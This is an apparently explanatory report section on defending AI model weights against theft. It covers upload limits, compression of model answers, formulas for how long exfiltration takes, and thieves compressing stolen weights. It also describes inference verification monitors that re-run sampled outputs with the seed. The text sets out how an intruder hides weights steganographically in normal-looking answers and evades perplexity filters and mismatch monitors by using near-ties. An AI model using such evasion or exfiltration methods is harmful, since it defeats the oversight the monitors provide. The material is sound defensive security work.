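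The most fundamental doubt is whether a private company can stop the most capable states. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Companies also can't draw on government intelligence for background checks, and the strongest NSA-certified encryption devices are available only to the government and its contractors. The SL5 draft would let a company's own security chief certify its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that would provide.

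They concede that developers may need government help with vetting, perhaps through classified contracts or new laws. A developer that can't stop an OC5 operation can still benefit from stopping less capable attackers, since RAND's scale treats these as separate goals. Nobody can yet test whether a complete SL5 system would stop an OC5 operation, because the accelerators now on sale lack some of the features it would require.

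## Calculations and experiments on how long a theft would take

Researchers can evaluate an upload limit without waiting for new chips, because the basic calculation is the size of the weights divided by the limit. If the only link out of a data centre carries at most 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controls every machine behind it needs ten days to send out a terabyte. For a real service, the time depends on how much data customers need, how much of that traffic a thief could use, and how far the operator and the thief can each compress what they send.

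### Why a limit can work on a compromised server

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2024) argues that limiting uploads slows the theft of weights because they are far larger than the answers a model sends to each customer. This holds even if an intruder fully controls the inference servers and goes undetected, provided that the intruder can't change the limit itself. Upload limits can't protect a company's emails or source code, because any connection fast enough for ordinary business is also fast enough to steal such small files.

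In the most ambitious version, a model's total uploads over its working life would stay below the size of its weights. Greenblatt thought this might be possible because, for a fixed amount of computing power, a developer gets the most capable model by training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A developer that ran its best model on vastly more tokens than that would have done better to spend more on training. Most of the tokens a model processes are input from users, which never has to leave the data centre, so the number of tokens it generates might be roughly as large as its number of parameters.

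Greenblatt illustrated this with an estimate for GPT-6, which was then years away, assuming weights of 100 terabytes and enough output to write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, all those books would fit into 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. The 100-terabyte figure assumed that weights would grow tenfold with each generation, but the published Kimi K3 weights take up only 1.56 terabytes. The same books would take up more than six times as much space as those weights.

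A developer can't set the limit below what its customers need, and their demand varies during the day. Suppose a service sends out 1 terabyte on an average day but runs at twice its average rate in the busiest hour. A cap on speed alone must allow twice the average rate all day, which leaves a thief about a terabyte of unused capacity. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) suggests a limiter that permits short bursts but also caps the daily total. With a daily cap of 1.1 terabytes, the thief could take only 0.1 terabytes before the limiter began blocking answers to customers.

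The limit also has to work against someone who controls the computers. Greenblatt proposes a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance for people, power and cables. The outgoing cable would be physically too slow to carry the weights quickly. Optical splitters would send copies of its traffic to several independent counters, some perhaps from different manufacturers, so that one hidden flaw couldn't disable them all. The design would also have to keep an intruder from hiding much data in the timing of messages. Rinberg thinks the limiter would take fewer than 200 lines of code, which makes it easier to check than most security software. Rinberg also notes that Anthropic already limits uploads.

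An intruder who can't get the weights out could still run unmonitored requests on the model where it is. Greenblatt considers this a serious problem but a smaller one than theft. Physical theft would also remain possible. In 2024 Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that limits and compression would at least be a useful line of defence. These are personal estimates, and Greenblatt isn't a security expert and didn't have developers' private traffic figures.

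### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* sorts thefts into three speeds by how much time defenders have to respond. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, so an alarm is of little use. For example, the thief might compromise 10,000 servers and send one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server, so a generous limit on each server wouldn't stop the theft. The developer needs to limit the total data leaving all the servers.

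An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives staff time to investigate an alarm, freeze the accounts that receive suspicious answers, isolate servers and stop the transfer. Rinberg's main argument for upload limits is that they turn fast thefts into intermediate ones. The extra time helps only if staff use it well. At OpenAI in June 2026, the staff on call traced an alarm to its source and let the test continue, so a few more days alone would not have been enough.

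Monitoring can slow a thief further, because avoiding alarms means sending less data each day. The theft may then take months or years. Rinberg suggests that after about two years the stolen model would no longer matter, because newer ones would be meaningfully different. This is plausible for a thief who wants to compete with the developer, but a state that wants a model for a particular purpose, such as finding software flaws, might still find an old one useful.

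The developer can also make theft harder at any transfer speed by requiring each message that leaves an inference server to match an incoming request, and by verifying the identity of heavy users. An intruder inside the data centre then can't start a transfer alone and needs outside accounts to receive the data.

### A formula for the length of a theft

Davis Brown, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues calculate how long such a transfer would take in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Their intruder controls an inference server and can read the weights, but can't carry anything out of the building. The defender inspects outgoing messages to make sure they look like normal answers. The intruder therefore uses steganography, which means hiding data inside messages that look ordinary, and sends the answers to accounts that the thief has created. The number of days this takes is

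T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

and the probability that the thief finishes before anyone notices is

(1 − p)^T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a text service | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights in bits | 2.88 × 10^13 | 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits |
| c | Compression ratio | 1 or 1/32 | No compression, or very strong compression |
| E | Bits each user receives per day | 240,000 | Ten pages of 500 words, with 6 characters per word and 8 bits per character |
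| N | Accounts the thief uses each day | 200,000 | 0.2% of 100 million daily users |
| s | Share of the output that can carry hidden data | 0.1 | About 5 hidden bits in a word of 40 bits |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.1% | Assumption |

The thief in this example receives 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief compresses them to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes 187.5 days.

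If the daily chance of detection, p, is 0.1%, the theft has a 0.25% chance of success without compression and an 83% chance with it. But the 0.1% is a guess, and Brown and colleagues call the value of p highly situational. If p were 1%, the compressed theft would succeed only 15% of the time.

The dwell times of real intruders allow a rough check on the daily chance of detection. Mandiant's espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, which corresponds to a constant daily chance of about 0.57%. The BRICKSTORM average of 393 days corresponds to about 0.25%.

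| Daily chance of detection | Basis | Chance of completing a theft of 187.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Assumption by Brown and colleagues | 83% |
| 0.25% | Average stay of the BRICKSTORM intruders | 62% |
| 0.57% | Median stay in Mandiant's espionage cases | 34% |
| 1% | Illustration | 15% |

The two middle rows are based on intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so the true chance of detection may be lower. But those intruders mostly took emails and code, and someone who alters millions of answers a day leaves more evidence than they did.

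The formula also keeps p the same however active the intruder is, although more activity gives defenders more to notice. With p fixed at 0.1%, a thief who triples the number of accounts finishes the compressed theft in 62.5 days and raises the chance of success from 83% to 94%. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that, for one detector, the chance of an alarm depended on how much hidden data each token carried. If p rose in proportion to the data sent, tripling the accounts would also triple p, and the chance of success would stay at 83%. Only the total amount of data would then matter, so compression would help the thief as much as before, but sending the data faster would no longer help.

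Brown and colleagues' example gives a theft time of 6,000 days, while Rinberg estimates that a limit set at the level of normal traffic would delay a theft by only about one day. The results differ mainly because the thief in Brown and colleagues' example can use only a small share of the traffic. Rinberg assumes a developer that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day and a model that also takes up 1 terabyte. In Brown and colleagues' example, all 100 million users together receive 3 terabytes a day and the weights take up 3.6 terabytes, so a thief who could use all the traffic would need 1.2 days. Their thief has 0.2% of the users and can use a tenth of what those users receive, which is one part in 5,000 of the traffic, so the theft takes 5,000 times as long.

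Rinberg's one-day estimate is a worst case that assumes no customer receives a real answer. A reader of the post objected that somebody would notice if every request failed for 24 hours, and Rinberg agreed. The estimate is still useful because it holds for any way of hiding data, known or unknown. If the thief could use only a tenth of the traffic, the theft would take ten days.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

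Developers need compressed weights that still run quickly, whereas a thief can spend time and computing power on repairing them after the theft.

Brown and colleagues tested how much further this lets a thief compress the weights. They divided the weights of each layer into small groups and sorted similar groups into clusters. They stored one shared list of typical groups and, for each group, only the number of its cluster. They repeated the procedure up to four times on the errors that remained. The compression damages the model, so they trained it again on public text after decompressing it.

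The experiments used two open Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column of the table shows AQLM, a leading method for compressing models that still have to run efficiently.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score after retraining | MMLU score with AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
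| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | about 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. That is about 14-fold compression, slightly less than the 16-fold that Brown and colleagues report for this result. Random weights put through the same retraining scored 25.6, no better than guessing, so the retraining did not simply teach the model everything again.

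The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at about 1.5 bits. At the two milder settings, the new method was roughly level with AQLM. Part of the reason may be that Brown and colleagues retrained the larger model on 50 million tokens and the smaller one on 1 billion, so the larger model got about 90 times fewer tokens per parameter. But model size and retraining changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

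Retraining a stolen leading model could itself be a large project. At the ratio of tokens to parameters that worked for the smaller Qwen2 model, a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would need about 1.2 trillion tokens, though nobody has tested whether it would need that many. The thief would also have to run the compression on the developer's servers, where someone might notice the extra work, although Brown and colleagues suggest doing it in small pieces.

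An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed compression of up to 16-fold. The 2026 paper raises this to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence is much weaker. For the higher figure, the researchers compressed the weights of Meta's Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would reduce about 140 gigabytes to less than one. The average error in the weights stayed very low, but the researchers lacked the resources to test what the compressed model could still do.

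A compressed model could have a low average error and still work badly, because the errors could fall on the differences between weights that matter most. Larger networks also tend to have smaller individual weights, which lowers the average squared error even if the compression is no better. 100-fold compression without serious damage is a conjecture until somebody retrains and tests a model of that size.

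The table below applies the formula to each level of compression, with the same text service and a daily detection chance of 0.1%.

| Bits per parameter | Evidence that the model would still work | Days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Full-precision weights | 6,000 | 0.25% |
| 4.5 | Kimi K3 as published | 1,688 | 18% |
| 3.01 | Qwen2-7B lost 5 points | 1,129 | 32% |
| 1.15 | Qwen2-1.5B lost 1.6 points | 431 | 65% |
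| 0.5 | None at this exact level; Qwen2-1.5B lost 8.1 points at 0.58 bits | 187.5 | 83% |
| 0.1 | Weight error in Llama-3-70B only | 37.5 | 96% |

The 187.5-day estimate assumes slightly more compression than anyone has tested for its effect on capability, and in the closest test the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over random guessing. The 6,000-day estimate is also unrealistic, because an intruder on an inference server may find weights that rounding has already shrunk to a quarter of their full size. Compared with stealing a 4.5-bit file, the best well-tested compression shortens the theft by a factor of four rather than fourteen.

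### How far a developer can compress the answers

Developers can also compress the model's answers, which lets them lower the upload limit without cutting off any customers. Greenblatt proposes an inner data centre that holds the protected model and an outer one that communicates with users. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the developer is willing to risk losing. The inner data centre uses the weaker model to compress each answer, and the outer one uses its copy to restore the text.

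The technique, called arithmetic coding, uses less space for a token that the weaker model expects than for a surprising one:

bits needed = −log2(probability of the token)

A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. The better the weaker model predicts the protected model's answers, the less data has to leave the inner data centre.

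In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how well real conversations between people and chatbots compress. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, the compression ratio was 0.18. They then trained small add-ons for ten topics, such as code and role-play, and using the add-on for the matching topic reduced the ratio to 0.09. A program that chose the add-on from the user's question alone reached 0.10, although it identified the topic correctly only 55% of the time. Add-ons for the wrong topic still reduced the ratio to 0.13 on average, probably because all the conversations had a similar style.

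This compression is lossless, so users would receive the same text. But a ratio of 0.09 is about 1.3 bits per token, more than ten times the 0.1 bits estimated for GPT-6. Fabien Roger's experiments for Greenblatt's essay got below 1 bit per token by training a small model to imitate a larger one. Those models were weak by today's standards, and Roger had turned off the randomness in their answers, which makes the answers easier to predict.

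A developer can save more space if the exact wording doesn't matter. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus, a large Anthropic model, rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems "as succinctly as possible", and then compressed the rewrites. The compression ratio was 0.039 with one rewrite and 0.034 when they kept the smallest of ten, which hardly affected accuracy. They did not measure whether the rewrites were clear or complete, which would matter to a student who wanted an explanation.

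Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. It works like the game Twenty Questions:

1. Claude Haiku, a smaller model in the outer data centre, tries to solve the user's problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether a certain step is correct.
3. Opus, in the inner data centre, answers each question with one bit. The questions don't have to travel, because the inner data centre can run an identical copy of Haiku and generate them there.
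4. Haiku uses the ten answers to revise its solution.

A full Opus solution to a competition maths problem averages 1,083 tokens, or about 18,000 bits, so sending ten bits instead would reduce the data by a factor of about 1,800. Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not. The table shows how many Haiku solved after the ten questions. In the last column, Haiku answered its own questions, so no data had to leave the inner data centre.

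| Test | Problems | Solved with answers from Opus | Solved with answers from Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
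| Very hard questions (HLE) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

The ten bits from Opus made little difference on most tests. Haiku improved mainly because it checked its own work, and on competition maths it did better without Opus. The highest figure, 72.2%, comes from only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct solution while it answered, which a developer couldn't provide for real customers.

The transcripts show some reasons for the failures. Haiku sometimes asked about every step of a solution whose basic approach was wrong, and Opus confirmed the steps. On programming tasks, Haiku asked about minor improvements and missed the bug. Yes-or-no questions also can't easily convey a fact the smaller model lacks, such as the decimals of a square root. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended tasks such as creative writing or advice.

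Rinberg estimates how long each kind of compression would delay the worst-case theft, again for a 1-terabyte model and 1 terabyte of daily text.

| What leaves the inner data centre | Compression ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1 | 1 day |
| Losslessly compressed text | 0.18 | 5 days |
| The same, with add-ons for each topic | 0.09 | 10 days |
| Compressed short rewrites | 0.034 to 0.039 | 20 days |
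| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days |

The estimate for rewrites is conservative, since the measured ratios would give 25 days or more. The delay would reach 250 days only if the question method worked for every request, and Rinberg says it isn't ready for use. A developer would need to fall back on another method whenever it failed. If ten bits were enough for half of the text and the other half needed lossless compression at a ratio of 0.09, the delay would be about 22 days.

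A thief who compresses the weights partly offsets the developer's compression of its answers. For weights the size of the published Kimi K3 file and a service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, a thief who used the whole limit would need 1.6 days with no compression on either side. If the developer compressed its answers to 0.09 of their original size and the thief compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter, the theft would take about 4.5 days. The developer's compression alone would make the theft take about eleven times as long, but with both it would take only about three times as long.

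### Whether traffic has outgrown the weights

Upload limits become less effective as a service grows, unless its models grow at the same rate. In October 2025, OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, 20 times as many as two years earlier (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*). A year later, Google's API was processing nearly 32 billion a minute, up 40% in three months (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*).

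Models seem to have grown only two or three times larger since 2023, while traffic has grown by far more. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion parameters for a model like GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A reader's comment under Rinberg's post cites Elon Musk as giving figures of 3 trillion for Grok 3 and Grok 4 and 6 trillion for Grok 5.

The totals for a whole company exaggerate the problem because they include input from customers and cover several models, while a thief wants one. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that the model reached that total between its launch on 18 November and 4 December, which is about 6 trillion tokens a day. The reader's comment suggests that roughly a tenth of a company's tokens are output. If that share holds for Gemini 4 Neon, the model would send out about 1.25 terabytes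 of text a day through the API, at 2 bytes per token.

Google has not published the size of Gemini 4 Neon. If it were as large as the Kimi K3 file, its total output would exceed the size of its weights in 30 hours. Losslessly compressing the output to 9% of its original size would extend this to two weeks, and reaching the hoped-for 0.1 bits per token would extend it to about 200 days. The compression that researchers have demonstrated therefore looks insufficient for the original idea of keeping a popular model's lifetime uploads below the size of its weights.

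A limit can still slow a theft enough to be useful. A large developer serves a popular model from many data centres, and a thief who has broken into only one can use only that one's limit. If ten data centres shared the load of the example equally, sending the weights out of one would take at least 12 days with no compression on either side. A developer can also keep a model's hidden reasoning and rejected draft answers inside the data centre, and these may make up a good part of the output tokens. The reader's own estimate is wider, at 1 to 10 terabytes of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 terabytes of weights. The worst-case theft could then take from about two and a half hours to ten days.

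The size advantage is greatest for models with few users, such as an unreleased model that a developer uses only for its own research. If most of the results stay on an internal network, the limit on outgoing data can be very low. Limits protect small files much less. In Rinberg's example, an intruder could take a private 100-megabyte add-on for a public model in 2.4 hours from an office that sends out 1 gigabyte a day.

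Images and video threaten upload limits more than growth in text does, because they need far more data per user. Brown and colleagues estimated the daily data for four kinds of service. The theft times below come from their formula and assume that the thief still has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the output.

| What an average user receives in a day | Bits per user | Theft time without compression | Theft time at c = 1/32 |
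|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 187.5 days |
| Text and one image | 12.2 million | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 243 million | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last row describes a hypothetical future in which the average user talks to a moving avatar for half an hour every day. But even a single image per user would cut the time needed for a theft with compression from six months to less than four days.

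A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the language model away from the machines that produce sound and pictures, as Brown and colleagues recommend. At 150 words a minute, half an hour of speech is 4,500 words, or about 216,000 bits of text. The same speech as an MP3 file is 230 million bits, roughly a thousand times more. If the language model sends only the words to a separate speech server, a low limit on the data passing between the two can protect its weights. This works less well for a model that generates the sound or picture itself, because more than text has to leave the machines that hold the weights.

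The share of the output that a thief can use affects the result more than any of these choices. Suppose the thief has compressed weights like Kimi K3's to 1.15 bits per parameter and the service sends out 1.25 terabytes of text a day. The theft takes about eight hours if the thief can use all of that output, but more than four years if the thief can use only one part in 5,000. Greenblatt expected thieves to get only a small share, because users would notice strange answers and because huge amounts of fake traffic would be hard to generate for long without detection. A developer that wants better assurance has to check whether the answers leaving its servers are the ones its model would have produced.

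## Experiments on checking a model server's answers

An inference server is a good place for such a check because it does only one job. Brown and colleagues observe in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that it answers requests in a consistent format, whereas conventional APT detectors have to search large volumes of varied logs. A defender can therefore describe normal output fairly precisely, and simple packet inspection will catch some departures from it. The server's workload is harder to check than its answers because its use of memory and computing power varies widely. Summarising a book takes far more of both than answering a one-line question, so an intruder's extra work could look like ordinary heavy use.

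### Why filters miss well-hidden data

A careless thief would send the weights undisguised, as long strings of numbers. A filter can search answers for such strings, but a thief who knows about the filter can write the numbers as words.

A perplexity filter is harder to evade. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose. The defender runs a reference model over each answer and flags any with unusually high perplexity. The filter misses well-hidden data because a sentence usually has several plausible continuations. A thief can use the hidden data to choose among them, producing text that reads normally and has low perplexity.

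Better filters can't fully solve this problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg, Adam Karvonen and colleagues, cites a 2002 theorem that applies if ordinary cryptography is possible. It shows that for any filter that runs efficiently, there is some way to hide data that the filter flags barely more often than text with no hidden data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this method is practical to compute. Another result shows that no method can reliably hide more bits in a text than the text's randomness allows, so a defender can limit hidden data by removing randomness, even without being able to recognise the data.

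### Re-running a sample of the answers

A chatbot's answers vary because a program picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. The random numbers come from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that only looks random, so anyone who has the seed can compute the same sequence.

Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and gives "warm" a probability of 50%, "mild" 30% and "cold" 20%. One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 in these proportions, so "warm" covers 0 to 0.5, "mild" 0.5 to 0.8 and "cold" 0.8 to 1. If the next random number is 0.62, the program writes "mild". A perplexity filter would accept any of the three words, but someone with the seed can recompute that number and see that only "mild" is correct. The experiments below used another method that also leaves one correct token, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a seeded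 random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

Inference verification uses the seed to check answers after the server has produced them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. An API server, which sits between the inference server and the customers, logs every request and answer, together with the seed, the model release and the software version.
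2. An isolated verification server picks a random sample from the log, in a way that the intruder can't predict.
3. It runs each request and its answer through a trusted copy of the model to get the probabilities at every position in the answer.
4. It recomputes the random numbers from the seed and scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to choose it.
5. It flags tokens with low scores, and the security team investigates significant discrepancies.

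The verification server checks each token given the tokens that the customer received before it. If it wrote its own answer instead and compared the two, a harmless early difference would make the rest of the two texts diverge, because different words follow "the cat sat on" and "the cat sat beside". Since the customer's text already exists, the model can process every position at once, which is typically three to five times as efficient as writing a short text token by token.

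### Why honest servers disagree

Two honest runs with the same seed can give slightly different answers, so a difference alone does not prove that something was wrong. The answers differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A chip may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, and different chips use different methods. The effect can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, because a tiny rounding difference can change which parts they use.

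These differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the weather example, a small shift in the probabilities wouldn't change the word chosen with a random number of 0.62, but it could with 0.4999. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues found that rounding could change the choice for only about 2% of tokens. They also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of token positions, all the answers that had matched up to that point continued with the same token. For Llama-3.1-8B, run on the researchers' own machine under controlled conditions, the figure was 99.8%.

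The verification server has to accept the tokens that an honest server might have chosen, and a thief can use the same freedom to hide data. The limit at each position is

hidden bits ≤ log2(number of acceptable tokens)

A thief can hide no data at a position where the check accepts only one token, and at most 1 bit where it accepts two. If the check accepts two tokens at 2 of every 100 positions and one at the rest, the thief can hide at most 2 bits in 100 tokens. Without a check, each token from a model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens could carry about 17 bits, so 100 tokens could carry about 1,700 bits.

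As with conventional detectors, a stricter threshold has a price: it leaves fewer acceptable tokens but flags more honest ones.

### The security game and its theorem

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues express the thief's task as a game so that they can prove limits for every way of hiding data. A string of n random bits stands for the weights. An intruder on the inference server knows the bits and the seed, and writes an answer of up to ℓ tokens. A checking rule, which also has the seed, either flags the answer or lets it pass. If the answer passes, an accomplice outside the data centre tries to work out all n bits from the answer and the seed.

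An accomplice who guesses succeeds with probability 1 in 2^n. The researchers call a rule (α, ε)-secure if it flags an honest answer with probability at most α and no thief can beat guessing by more than ε.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers a rule based on surprise, which is −log2 of the probability that an honest server would have produced the answer with that seed. The rule flags an answer if its average surprise is more than τ bits per token. In that case

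ε ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) ÷ 2^n

Every answer that passes has an honest probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) answers can pass. A thief who has to pick one of them can therefore convey at most ℓτ bits, whatever code they use.

If an answer has 100 tokens and the threshold is 0.1 bits per token, at most 2^10 = 1,024 different answers can pass, so the thief can send at most 10 bits. If the secret has 20 bits, the thief's advantage over guessing is at most 1,023 ÷ 1,048,576, or about one in a thousand. A real theft would be spread over a huge number of answers, and the bits from each would add up.

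The theorem also gives a limit on false alarms:

α ≤ V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. This half of the theorem is no practical help. For the 100-token answer and a vocabulary of 151,936, the limit on α is about 2^1711, and a limit above 1 says nothing about a probability. It falls below 1 only if τ is more than about 17 bits per token, when the rule would let a thief send as much as an unchecked server could. The false-alarm rate therefore has to come from measurements.

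Two more theorems cover an accomplice who doesn't have the seed. One assumes that the thief has little time to search for convenient answers and that the random number for each token depends on the tokens before it. Under those assumptions, if 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, the thief can hide only slightly more than 0.02 bits per token. The other theorem has stricter conditions and should give a tighter limit, but its formula as printed gives 0.86 bits for the same figures, so it probably contains a mistake.

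### What the tests found

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then counted the acceptable tokens at each position and calculated how much data a perfect thief could have hidden in the answers, without staging a theft.

The theorem assumes that the rule uses the true probability of each token, but the verification server can only estimate it. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, about 0.1% of honest tokens got the worst possible score. The researchers therefore added a second test. A token with a bad score counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top candidates (roughly the top eight in the main test) and as "dangerous" otherwise. In their calculation, a suspicious token can carry 3 bits and a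 dangerous one the full 17.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the output's theoretical capacity, which slows a theft by a factor of at least 200. A service that sends out 1 terabyte of text a day would leak at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing 1 terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the protection slightly.

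The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10^−2 in its abstract and as 10^−2 percent, or 10^−4, in its list of contributions. The percentage is correct, because the graphs show the rate as a percentage of honest tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also cites the rate as 10^−4. At that rate, an honest server would trigger about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, so about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one.

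The 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who fills every token with data, which produces gibberish that any perplexity filter would catch. Brown and colleagues instead assume a thief who hides 5 bits in each word of normal-looking text. If a token is about three quarters of a word, verification would slow that thief about 40-fold.

The protection also depends on the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) repeated the measurement on six models and found slowdowns of 146-fold to 254-fold with ordinary prompts, but only 60-fold to 118-fold when the attacker also chose the prompts. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the smallest slowdown in both cases. At a 60-fold slowdown, the theft that takes more than 200 days in the original estimate would take about two months. Kezins recommends adjusting the tolerance to how uncertain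 the model is at each position. The same weakness would affect the proposal in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) to police agreements on AI computing by limiting the output that can't be explained by permitted work.

Doubling the traffic halves the time a theft takes. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 hidden bits per token, the cluster could leak 1 terabyte in under three days. This worst case assumes that the thief controls every answer and the cluster never idles. Such a cluster would generate about 35 trillion tokens a day, nearly six times what Google's Gemini 4 Neon handled through the API in its first weeks, including input. Even so, a very large service can't rely on verification alone to make a theft take months.

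### Thieves who stay within normal variation

A thief can try to avoid detection by hiding a little data in each of many answers, so that no single token looks bad enough to investigate. The 2025 paper deliberately leaves the developer to decide how to combine scores from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the simple rule of raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. On three of their four models, this rule raised a false alarm in every honest series of 250 answers, and on the fourth it did so in at least 98% of them. The 250 test answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 tokens would produce about seven false alarms.

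Counting mismatches isn't enough either. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens from honest servers differed from the verification server's choice, and 41% to 87% of their answers contained at least one difference, depending on the model. Most of these mismatches were near-ties, where the top two tokens had almost the same total. A mismatch where the correct token had a clear lead is much harder to explain by rounding.

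Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built a test on this distinction. They first measured how often honest answers contain mismatches at several sizes of lead. Their monitor then works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, before each new answer, that such mismatches have become more frequent. The alarm goes off if the gambler reaches 200 units. If the server is honest, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. After allowing for errors in the initial measurements, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, hardware and software stay like those in the initial measurements, so a developer would have to repeat the measurements after a change.

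When the thief couldn't see the seed, the monitor detected every simulated theft on all four models, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Thieves who knew the seed were harder to detect because they could restrict themselves to near-ties. The table shows the share of these thefts that the monitor found within 250 answers.

| Model | Slowest theft tested | Intermediate | Fastest |
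|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

The monitor almost completely failed on the two models in the lower rows, both mixture-of-experts models. Their honest runs differ three to four times as often as those of the other models, which makes theft harder to detect. The researchers point out that four models are too few to show that the architecture is responsible. The simulated series for each setting all came from the same 250 answers, so the percentages may not hold for another service.

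If each token leaks 0.03 bits and takes up 2 bytes, as before, a thief who controlled all the output of a service sending 1 terabyte a day would need almost a year and a half to steal 1 terabyte of weights. At that rate, the thief could send a 32-byte encryption key in about 30 answers. If the key unlocks a stored checkpoint that the thief can copy by another route, slowing down the inference server won't protect the model.

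Keeping the seed off the compromised server would therefore help a great deal. The developer could move the random choice of tokens to a separate machine, which would receive the probabilities and return the chosen token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues treat the case where the thief has the seed as a stress test because they don't assume the seed would stay secret if an intruder took over the whole server.

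### What verification takes for granted

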